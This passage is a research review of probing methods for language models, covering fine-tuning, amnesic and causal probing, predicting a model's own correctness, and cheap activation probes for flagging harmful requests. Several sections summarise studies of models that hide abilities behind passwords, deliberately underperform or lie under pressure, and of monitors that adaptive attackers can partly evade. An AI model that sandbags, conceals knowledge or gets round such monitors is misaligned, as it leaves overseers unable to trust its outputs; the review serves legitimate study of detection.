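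Donoway and colleagues expect the bits a model absorbs per example to follow different patterns when training reveals an ability and when it teaches one. If the ability is already there, the first examples contribute most, and the bits per example fall steadily as the dataset grows. If the model has to learn an ability with several parts, the bits per example can rise at first, because later examples become useful only once the model has learned the earlier parts. They report both patterns in models of one to 14 billion parameters. After they taught a model to multiply using a different notation, a task that had looked like teaching began to look like revealing. *Bits That Count* reports that a few bits from a single example can sometimes unlock a large share of a model's best performance.

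The method's result depends on the training procedure, so a badly chosen learning rate can change it. Learning the answer format also produces a quick early gain, which can look like the release of a hidden ability. The measure tracks only how much predictions improve, so a model absorbs bits whether it learns a shortcut or the intended property.

A more direct test uses models whose hidden abilities are known in advance. In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) trained language models to show certain abilities only when given a password, then tried to bring out those abilities without it. According to their summary, fine-tuning worked best, giving the model examples in the prompt worked moderately well, and adding vectors to its internal states did not work. A method can therefore fail to bring out an ability that the model has, which is another reason not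 to infer ignorance from a failed probe. But a deliberately hidden ability may be easier to restore than one that pretraining left only partly developed.

There is good evidence that fine-tuning often reveals abilities a model already has, but how much it reveals and how much it teaches varies by task. Classifying discourse relations probably involves both. A pretrained model may already represent that one event caused another, but it still has to learn which of 17 labels a particular project's annotators would choose. Plotting the absorbed bits for each dataset would help show how much of the fine-tuned system's lead comes from learning these conventions.

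### From decodable to used

None of these outcomes shows that the model uses the probed property. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, 2020) demonstrated that a model can encode properties even when its task does not require them.

They trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. For one version of the task, they kept only pairs in which every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help predict the answer. They then probed these networks for tense and compared them with networks trained on the same number of ordinary pairs. They did the same for whether the subject and the object were singular or plural. The table shows probing accuracy, in percent, for a network that averages its states over the sentence. Chance is 50%.

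| Property | Pretrained word vectors, ordinary pairs | Pretrained word vectors, property constant | Random word vectors, ordinary pairs | Random word vectors, property constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9 | 82.8 | 63.8 | 63.1 |
| Number of the subject | 79.5 | 78.8 | 68.5 | 69.1 |
| Number of the object | 76.1 | 75.5 | 63.9 | 63.8 |

Making a property useless for the task hardly changed how well a probe could read it. Much of the accuracy came from the pretrained word vectors, but probes could read all three properties above chance even in networks that started with random vectors.

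An artificial task showed the same thing more cleanly. The network had to judge whether two strings of letters began with the same letter, and the researchers inserted a "c" at a random place in half of the strings. The "c" had no connection with the answer, but a probe could still detect it well above chance. Smaller networks did just as well on the task but kept less of this information. These networks were older and far smaller than today's language models, whose states have much more room for unused information.

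To find out whether a model uses a property, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, removed it:

1. Train a linear probe to predict the property from BERT's states.
2. Project the states so that they no longer vary along the directions this probe relies on.
3. Train a new probe on the altered states, and repeat until no linear probe does noticeably better than always guessing the most common label.
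4. Pass the altered states to BERT's output layer and measure how often it still predicts the right word.

Removing anything from the states may do damage, so the researchers also removed the same number of random directions. BERT's states have 768 dimensions. Before any removal, its word accuracy was about 94%, which is high because the input included the word BERT had to predict.

| Property | Probe's accuracy (%) | Directions removed | Word accuracy without the property (%) | Word accuracy without random directions (%) |
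|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation to another word | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Broad part of speech | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of name | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

BERT's output layer evidently relies on parts of speech but not on phrase boundaries. Probes detected the boundaries with more than 83% accuracy, yet removing them made no real difference, though the model may have used them in earlier layers. When the researchers hid the words that BERT had to predict, removing the boundaries did lower its accuracy by about 1 to 1.5 points, so whether a property counts as used can depend on the task.

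Elazar and colleagues conclude that BERT needs information about grammatical relations, but their result supports this only weakly. Removing the information lowered the score by 87 points, while removing 738 random directions lowered it by 82, because hardly anything was left of the states. The difference that supports their conclusion is therefore only about five points.

They also report that probing accuracy did not correlate with the effect of removal (the rank correlation was 0.085). With only six properties, even a strong correlation could easily have gone undetected. The result for phrase boundaries is better evidence that a high probing score does not imply that the model uses the property.

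Probes sometimes find information that a model uses. Belinkov describes a 2018 experiment by Giulianelli and colleagues, who used a probe for singular and plural to adjust a language model's states. The adjustment improved the model's predictions on sentences designed to test subject-verb agreement.

### Causal tests from 2025 and 2026

More recent experiments intervene on smaller parts of a model's states. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) examined a probe for truth in Gemma 2 9B. They told the model to answer deceptively when judging whether statements were true. They used a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to split each state into a few active features out of a possible 16,384.

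The researchers ranked these features by how closely they aligned with the probe's weights and, separately, by how strongly a small change in them would shift the model's choice between "True" and "False". Only 12 features appeared in the top 100 of both rankings. The researchers then removed groups of features and counted how often the model's answer changed.

Removing features from the top of both rankings changed up to 27% of the answers, compared with about 6% for features that ranked high only for the probe and 1% for random features. The gap between the first two groups was smaller in a stricter test, where the researchers chose the features on one half of the statements and removed them on the other. The figures were then 12.2%, 8.5% and 1.0%.

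The shared features were partly chosen for their influence on the output, so their larger effect is not surprising. The small effect of the features the probe weighted most heavily is more informative. When the selection also accounted for how active each feature was, the share of changed answers rose from 6.1% to 17.6%, so the probe was still useful for finding influential features. Removing the shared features did not make the model more honest. In one test of 800 statements, it changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only four from "False" to "True".

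A model can also use information that a linear probe can barely read. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied an image model that counts objects. In the middle layers, changing the states at the objects' positions affected the model's answer, although a linear probe could barely read the count from them. In the final layers, the probe read the count well from the states at those positions, but changing them had no effect. Because later layers can combine states in ways that a linear probe cannot, Elazar and colleagues' claim that a model cannot use information on which a probe does no better than chance is too strong.

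Probes may also fail to show where a model uses a property. In Chameleon-7B, a model of images and text, *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) found one direction that probes could read throughout the first 16 layers. Intervening on it mattered by far the most at one layer, which the probes' scores did not single out.

A mismatch between a probe and a model's answers is weaker evidence than an intervention. In *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma 2 9B a bracket-matching task. A probe identified the number of open brackets with 82.0% accuracy, while the model solved none of the problems. They take this to mean that the model had the right information but did not use it. But the number of open brackets is not enough to solve the problems when there are several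 kinds of bracket, because the model also has to track their order.

*Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) uses a design that could settle such cases. It pairs a question about whether one thing causes another with the same question reversed, and finds a direction in the states that separates the two. It then removes that direction or swaps its value between the paired questions. A swap is more informative than a removal because it should change the answer in a particular way, not just make it worse.

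Eichin and colleagues did not test whether the model uses what their probe found. Their argument that discourse relations must act through attention does not show that the model relies on the particular attention scores the probe reads. A researcher could test this by switching off the attention heads on which the probe relies most and measuring how well the model predicts a connective such as "because" between two spans. If its predictions worsened much more than when the same number of random heads were switched off, that would be evidence that the model uses what the probe found.

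### Predicting the results of fine-tuning

Probes can also be useful without any claim about what a model knows or uses. Zhu and colleagues used probing scores to predict how well models would do after fine-tuning. They probed each of 12 layers for seven properties from Conneau and colleagues' tests, such as tense, which gave 84 scores per model. They then fitted a linear formula across their 25 models:

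predicted fine-tuning accuracy = b + w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + w₃s₃

Here s₁, s₂ and s₃ are three of the model's probing scores, and the constant b and the weights w are fitted by regression. As a baseline, the researchers fitted the same kind of formula to random numbers. They tested the formulas on models left out of the fitting. With the best three scores for each task, the typical error was 42% to 81% smaller than the baseline's.

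| Fine-tuning task | Reduction in error (%) |
|---|---|
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 41.7 |
| Whether two sentences are paraphrases | 47.6 |
| Whether a film review is positive | 72.6 |
| Whether a sentence is grammatical | 75.7 |
| Whether two questions mean the same | 76.8 |
| Whether a passage answers a question | 80.5 |

These figures are probably too optimistic, because the researchers tried all 95,284 combinations of three scores and reported the best one for each task, using the same 25 models throughout. Without that search, using all 12 layers' scores for a single property reduced the error by about 38% to 43% on average, depending on the property.

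The 25 models were also not very varied, because 20 of them were copies of the other five that the researchers had damaged by training them on scrambled text. The formula may partly be detecting this damage. A stricter test would choose the three scores using four of the model families and predict the results for the fifth.

If the predictions hold up there, a developer could probe many versions of a model and fine-tune only the most promising. The best predictors were not always the most accurate probes, and several came from the first layer. That would be a problem for using the probes to explain what the models know, but it doesn't matter for choosing which models to fine-tune.

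## When the property is about the model itself

The main verb of a sentence has the same tense whichever model processes it. But two models can answer the same question differently, so whether an answer will be correct depends on the model as well as the question. Whether a model could give an answer that it leaves out also depends on both, as does whether a false answer is a lie or a mistake.

For these properties, a fine-tuned text classifier has a different role, as a baseline for the probe to beat. It has no access to the model under study, so its score shows how well a system can predict the property from the text alone. A probe that clearly outperforms it may be using information available only inside the model.

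### What counts as private

Even for these properties, a model's states carry no more information than the text. If a model always picks its most likely next token, its weights and the question determine its answer, so anyone with the weights could run the model and find out whether the answer is correct. A text classifier has to learn about the weights indirectly, from examples of questions the model got right or wrong. A probe takes the model's states as input, and these already reflect what the weights contain about each new question. Private information is therefore information about the model that is easy to read from its states but hard to work out from the text.

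A probe can predict a model's success without using any information private to the model. Suppose a model answers 90% of science questions and 10% of history questions correctly, on a test with equal numbers of each. A classifier that recognises only the topic can predict whether an answer will be right with 90% accuracy and an AUC of 0.90, even though it cannot distinguish right answers from wrong ones within either topic. A probe that had learned only this cue would easily beat a text classifier too weak to recognise topics, and the researcher might mistake its lead for evidence of self-knowledge in the model.

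### Cues in the question

In *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025) measured how much such cues contribute to predicting whether a model will answer correctly. They asked LLaMA-3-8B factual questions and trained a small network to predict, from the model's states before it answered, whether the answer would be right. As a baseline, they trained the same kind of network on the output of sBERT, a sentence encoder with only 22.7 million parameters. sBERT can represent a question's topic and form but stores few facts.

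| ParaRel dataset | Probe on LLaMA-3-8B (AUC) | sBERT floor (AUC) | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same topics in training and test | 0.888 | 0.826 | 0.062 |
| Different topics in training and test | 0.703 | 0.576 | 0.128 |

A tiny encoder with no access to LLaMA scores 0.826, so the probe's 0.888 is not strong evidence of self-knowledge. In this dataset, LLaMA answered nearly all questions correctly in some topics and nearly none in others, so a classifier can score well by recognizing the topic. Keeping the training and test topics apart lowered both scores but doubled the probe's lead, so the probe's lower score is better evidence of self-knowledge than its 0.888.

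Besides topic, the form of a question helps to predict whether a model will answer correctly, because a model can get half of all yes/no questions right by guessing. Incomplete answer keys provide another cue. If the key lists only physics as Daniel Bernoulli's field, the answer "mathematics" counts as wrong, and a classifier can learn which kinds of question have this problem.

Separating topics did not always increase the lead, which fell from 0.153 to 0.067 on a dataset of questions that require longer explanations. Seo and colleagues treat the lead as an approximate measure of the model's self-awareness, but LLaMA is hundreds of times larger than sBERT and may represent the question better. Some of the lead could come from subtle signs of difficulty in the question that a larger text encoder would also detect.

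A model's output probabilities can also provide information about the model without a probe. Seo and colleagues told LLaMA to answer in one word and used the probabilities of its most likely first tokens as a confidence score. With topics separated, this score had an AUC of 0.731 on ParaRel, slightly higher than the probe's 0.703.

### Predicting one model from another's states

A stricter control replaces the small encoder with a second language model, B, of similar ability to the original model, A. The researcher trains one probe to predict A's success from A's states, and another to predict A's success from B's states. Both models process the same question, but only A's states reflect what A has stored. If the two probes score the same, there is no evidence that the first probe uses information found only in A.

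Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, ran this test on Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, and later added the larger Qwen-3-32B. Their probes read the state of the question's last token, before the model answers. On the full test sets, A's states had almost no advantage. The main exception was Gemma, whose states led by about 0.02 on factual questions. But they were also often the best at predicting the other models' success, which suggests that Gemma's states represent questions better in general.

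However, agreement between models could hide private information. Any two of the three main models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the maths problems, so if one model's states reveal whether it will succeed, they also predict another model's success most of the time. Ashuach and colleagues therefore tested the same probes on only the questions where one model was right and the other wrong. The table shows the AUC of the probe on the model's own states minus that of the best probe on another model's states.

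| Model A | TriviaQA, all questions | TriviaQA, disagreements | HotpotQA, all questions | HotpotQA, disagreements | MATH, disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | +0.018 | +0.034 | +0.021 | +0.025 | −0.010 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.000 | +0.018 | −0.012 | +0.020 | −0.011 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | −0.010 | +0.015 | −0.007 | +0.015 | −0.004 |
| Qwen-3-32B | −0.010 | +0.022 | −0.006 | +0.015 | −0.009 |

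TriviaQA and HotpotQA test factual knowledge, and all eight leads on their disagreements were statistically significant. On Mintaka, a third factual dataset, only Llama's lead was significant. There was no lead on the maths problems, perhaps because their difficulty depends more on the problem than on which facts a model has stored. On factual questions, the lead was near zero in the early layers and began to grow at about layers 10 to 15, which fits the idea that it comes from recalling facts.

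The leads are small, at most 0.081 at the best layer. Ashuach and colleagues describe the factual lead as about 5%, but that figure is the share of the distance to a perfect score that the lead covers. Together, the leads and percentages imply that the probes on A's own states had AUCs of only about 0.5 to 0.6 on these factual disagreements.

For Gemma on HotpotQA, the implied AUCs are about 0.50 for its own states and 0.48 for the best other model's. A score below chance is possible because a probe on B's states partly learns when B succeeds, and on these questions A succeeds exactly when B fails. A's states may lead only because the probe on B's states scores below chance, even if A's states are uninformative. The lead is still evidence that some states carry information specific to one model, but it is not always evidence that A's states do.

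Ashuach and colleagues also replaced each question with a list of its names and nouns and ran the target model on the list. On the factual datasets, probes on the resulting states kept 54% to 75% of their performance above chance. Much of what the probes detect may therefore be how much the model has learned about a person or place, and other models have often learned about the same ones.

### Learning from a model's record

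Another way to test for private information is to fine-tune a text classifier on model A's record, a list of questions showing which ones A got right. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned large language models as classifiers of this kind in *Generalized Correctness Models*. One might expect a model trained on its own record to have an advantage, since it starts with the weights that produced the answers.

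Llama3-70B was no better than Qwen2.5-72B at predicting Llama's own success. Given only the questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, Llama's predictions were 77.6% accurate and Qwen's were 78.2% accurate. When the classifiers could also read the answers, Qwen was better than Llama at judging both models. Qwen knows more of the material (it scores 83.5% on the exam, against 78.3% for Llama), so it can more often tell whether an answer is right.

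Xiao and colleagues then trained one small classifier on the records of eight models, with the identity of the model that wrote each answer as an input. For Llama3.1-8B, its AUC was 0.890, compared with 0.857 for a classifier trained on that model's record alone. For Gemma3-27B, the scores were 0.865 and 0.811. These results show that a text classifier trained on a single model's record may be too weak a baseline. They don't establish that other models' records are as useful as a model's own, because the shared classifier had eight times as many examples.

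These results do not rule out private information. Xiao and colleagues averaged over all questions, so agreement between the models could have hidden a small advantage, as it did in the tests by Ashuach and colleagues. They also compared fine-tuned models with one another, so a probe on Llama's frozen states might still have found something that fine-tuning on the record did not.

### Predictions partway through an answer

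Once a model starts writing, its text also contains information about the model. A hesitant or hurried opening may suggest that the answer will be wrong, and a text classifier can detect this as well as a probe can.

Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, tested both kinds of predictor on a 2.6-billion-parameter model that runs its 48 layers four times for every token. The model solved logic puzzles by writing out its reasoning. The probe used the model's states over the first 48 tokens of reasoning, and Kirin excluded answers that had already stated a conclusion by then. The table compares predictors of whether the final answer would be correct.

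| Predictor | AUC |
|---|---|
| Probabilities of the tokens written so far | 0.515 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, fine-tuned with LoRA on the text | 0.552 |
| Weighted word counts | 0.641 |
| Length of the prompt and depth of the proof | 0.686 |
| Probe on the model's states | 0.758 |
| DeBERTa-v3-large, fine-tuned on the text | 0.770 |

The probe scores 0.206 higher than the fine-tuned Qwen classifier and 0.012 lower than the fine-tuned DeBERTa classifier. If Kirin had tried only Qwen, the probe's lead would have looked like good evidence of private information. DeBERTa's score is unstable, though. When Kirin labelled each answer by its first conclusion instead of its last, DeBERTa fell to 0.523 and the probe scored 0.777. The test had only 45 wrong answers, so all these scores are uncertain.

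To remove the effect of difficulty, Kirin compared pairs of answers to the same puzzle, one right and one wrong. In a second set of puzzles, the probe gave the right answer the higher score in 74% of 73 pairs. Token probabilities and facts about the question reached only 52%, but a classifier using word counts from the same text reached 75%, and DeBERTa about 72%. The probe had therefore detected a sign of success beyond difficulty, but that sign was also present in the text.

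That sign may have been how soon the model stated its answer. In 78% of the pairs in this set, the model stated its wrong answer sooner than its right one. The probe was correct in 76% of those pairs and in 52% of the other pairs. On school maths problems, and on another version of the model, the probe's scores for pairs were too close to chance to show an effect.

The cut-off point for the probe's input is another possible source of error. In an earlier test, Kirin let the probe use everything before the line marked "final answer". In 56% of the answers to one set of puzzles, the model had already stated the correct conclusion before that line, so a probe with access to that text may be checking an answer instead of predicting one.

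### Knowledge that a model does not express

A probe can also test whether a model has an answer that it fails to give. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, define a model's knowledge of a fact by how well a scoring method separates correct answers from plausible wrong ones:

K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs of a correct and a wrong answer)

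"Inside-Out: Hidden Factual Knowledge in LLMs" measures knowledge of a question by K, the share of pairs of one correct and one wrong answer in which the correct answer scores higher. It calls knowledge hidden when a score based on the model's internal states gives a higher K than any score based on its output probabilities. One test question is which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. The question is easy to get wrong because BMW makes an engine called the B58. Two correct and four wrong candidate answers make eight pairs. Scoring each answer by the probability that Gemma 2 9B would generate it ranked three pairs correctly. Asking Gemma whether each answer was true, and using the probability of "True" as the score, ranked five correctly. A linear probe on its internal states ranked all eight correctly.

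The full study covered about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question, the researchers sampled 1,000 answers from the model and added the correct one if it was missing. The probe had a higher K than every output-based score for all three models and all four kinds of fact. Its K was on average 40% higher than the best output-based score's, ranging from 14% higher for Llama to 57% higher for Gemma.

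For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one, although the model never generated it in 1,000 attempts. Using the probe to pick from the sampled answers raised accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%, so some of the hidden knowledge was useful in practice.

Only the probe had labelled training data, as in other comparisons between probes and a model's own output. It was trained on answers to about 2,000 other questions. Gekhman and colleagues made sure that the training questions did not give away the test answers, but the probe could still have learned what a correct record label or manufacturer tends to look like. A text classifier trained on the same questions and answers would test this. A probe on another model's states would show whether the knowledge is specific to this model or common to similar models.

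*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* includes controls of this kind. A small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, had to judge whether a candidate answer was valid given a premise. It answered "yes" in all 1,200 trials, so its accuracy was 50%. A probe on its states had an AUC of 0.964.

On a larger set of wrong candidates, the probe scored 0.962. A control probe given the candidate without the premise scored 0.817, so much of the probe's success could have come from how plausible the candidates were. The researchers then used wrong candidates that kept the same words but swapped the roles of two things. The control fell to 0.592, but the probe still scored 0.915, which is good evidence that the states reflect the premise.

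However, a probe trained on Qwen's states also worked on those of another model, Phi-3.5, with an AUC of 0.990. The validity of an answer depends on the text, and both models represented validity in a similar way. Phi-3.5's states therefore also contained the information that Qwen's output did not show.

Changing the model while keeping the text the same isolates information about the model more directly. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) adapts a police method in which a suspect sees the true detail of a crime among plausible alternatives. Its version presents a question with several candidate answers and uses the model's states to identify the one the model recognises. Recognition scores ranged from 0.85 to 0.93 for models that concealed answers, including models told to deceive and models trained to underperform.

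After unlearning, a kind of training meant to remove specific knowledge, recognition fell to the level for questions whose answers the model had never known. A text classifier would give the same prediction before and after, because the question and candidates have not changed. The drop must therefore come from the model. It could still reflect general damage to the states. Dingeto could check this by measuring recognition of facts that the unlearning was not meant to remove.

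### Lies and mistakes

A false statement is a lie only if the speaker believes something else, so the label depends on the model as well as the words. The MASK benchmark therefore prompts a model about a fact under neutral conditions to establish what it believes, then pressures it to say something different. The second answer is a lie if it contradicts the first, and a mistake if it is false but consistent with the first.

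Many other tests of deception tell the model to deceive. A text classifier that can read the instruction may then predict the label without any information about the model's beliefs. Natarajan and colleagues trained probes to tell honest instructions from deceptive ones. They left out the last five tokens of each training statement so that the probes would not learn to recognise false statements.

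The wording of the two instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance among 2,000 probes. The layer and the choice of training facts each explained less than 3%. On the part of MASK about facts the model knows, wording about lying under pressure raised the AUC from 0.374 to 0.697, though the researchers picked that wording after seeing the results. Natarajan and colleagues point out that earlier probes of this type also raised false alarms on fiction and role-play. This suggests that those probes partly detect a style of writing.

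Even an excellent score on such data would not show that a probe uses information found only inside the model, because the honest and deceptive conversations contain different text. A better test would run the same conversation, containing one false statement, through two models, only one of which has learned the relevant fact. If a probe flagged the statement only in that model, a text classifier could not reproduce the result.

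### States that lead to the right answer

In a study from November 2026, the model's own computation determines the labels. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, worked with LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on 25 reasoning tasks. They created the labels in four steps:

1. Ask the model to reason in writing, and store its state at each token of the reasoning.
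2. Ask the same question again, but tell the model to give only the answer.
3. Replace the last state of this second prompt with one of the stored states from the same layer, and let the model continue.
4. Label the stored state "recovering" if the answer is now correct and "failed" if it is not.

About 17% of LLaMA's states and 28% of Qwen's were recovering. Linear probes distinguished the two kinds on new questions with average AUCs of 0.84 for LLaMA and 0.80 for Qwen. The lowest AUC was 0.52, for Qwen on questions about causes.

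A probe might do well just by detecting how far the reasoning has gone, since earlier states recover the answer more often. To test this, Mehrafarin and Konstas shuffled the labels among states at the same position in different questions. Probes trained on the shuffled labels scored only 0.55 for LLaMA and 0.53 for Qwen, so position explains little of the result. Probes trained on one task also beat chance on another in 587 of 600 task pairs, for both models.

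These controls do not test whether the information is private. A text classifier could learn to recognise which stretches of reasoning contain the solution, so one useful control would be a classifier that reads the same reasoning up to the same token and predicts the same labels. Another would be a probe on Qwen's states as it processes LLaMA's reasoning. If either control matched the original probe, the probe would not have shown anything specific to LLaMA.

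The researchers also intervened on the states. For each question, they averaged the recovering states, subtracted half the average of the failed ones, and turned the last state of the answer-only prompt to point in the resulting direction.

| Condition | LLaMA 3.1 8B accuracy (%) | Qwen 2.5 7B accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 46 | 52 |
| Written reasoning | 69 | 77 |
| Answer only, question's own direction | 85 | 86 |
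| Answer only, average of failed states | 9 | 16 |
| Answer only, one direction per task | 46 | 50 |

The large difference between the third and fourth rows shows that the two groups of states affect the answer very differently. But a user could not get the 85% and 86% accuracies on new questions, because building the directions requires the correct answers. On a true/false question, a state that merely pushes the model towards "true" counts as recovering whenever "true" is correct. Selecting states with the answer key can therefore yield helpful ones even if they contain no reasoning.

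The intervention also does not directly test what the probes detect, because Mehrafarin and Konstas built its directions from averages of states, and the probes' weights pointed in quite different directions from these. The experiment shows that the labelled states affect the answer, but not that the model relies on the particular features the probes use.

### Useful detectors

A company that wants to flag dangerous requests needs a detector that catches enough of them, raises few false alarms and costs little to run. The company may not care whether a probe has found private information. For this purpose, the text classifier is an alternative to the probe, so its accuracy and cost both matter.

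*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) tests probes on Llama-3.3-70B for detecting conversations in which the model's output could contribute to serious harm, such as requests for medical advice. It compares them with other language models fine-tuned or prompted for the same task. GPT-4o assigned the labels from the text, so the property does not depend on Llama, and better results from the probes could not show that Llama has private information about it.

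The probes roughly matched language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters in average AUC over six test datasets, using about a millionth of the computation. They need so little because they reuse states that Llama already computes when it answers the user. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, however, the best probe detected 43% of the high-stakes conversations, while the best language model detected 55%. Prompting Llama-3.3-70B itself also gave a higher AUC than the probe on its states. The probe scored higher than the prompted model after further training on examples from the test datasets' development data, and as few as 32 examples helped significantly.

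Kramár and colleagues found a similar trade-off for requests for help with cyberattacks. Their best probes were about as accurate as prompted Gemini 2.5 models, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. They also tested a combined system that used the probe for clear cases and Gemini 2.5 Flash for uncertain ones. With about 8% of requests going to Flash, it had a lower error rate than either alone, though the margins of error were wide. Google has used the findings to deploy probes in Gemini. However, the techniques did not greatly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the detector.

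McKenzie and colleagues also got better results by combining a probe with a language model, even when the language model was the weaker of the two. The two systems evidently make different mistakes, which is useful in a detector. But two text classifiers can also make different mistakes, so this is not evidence of private information.

The two questions can have opposite answers for the same probe. Where models disagreed, Ashuach and colleagues' probes gave some evidence of private information, but their AUC of 0.5 to 0.6 is far too low for a practical detector. Kirin's probe did no better than DeBERTa on the logic puzzles, yet it could still be useful because it doesn't require running a second network. In a related test, rejecting the 30% of answers that a probe rated lowest raised accuracy on the rest by 4.2 points. But when several finished answers to the same question were available,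 checking whether they agreed worked so well that adding the early probe made no measurable difference.
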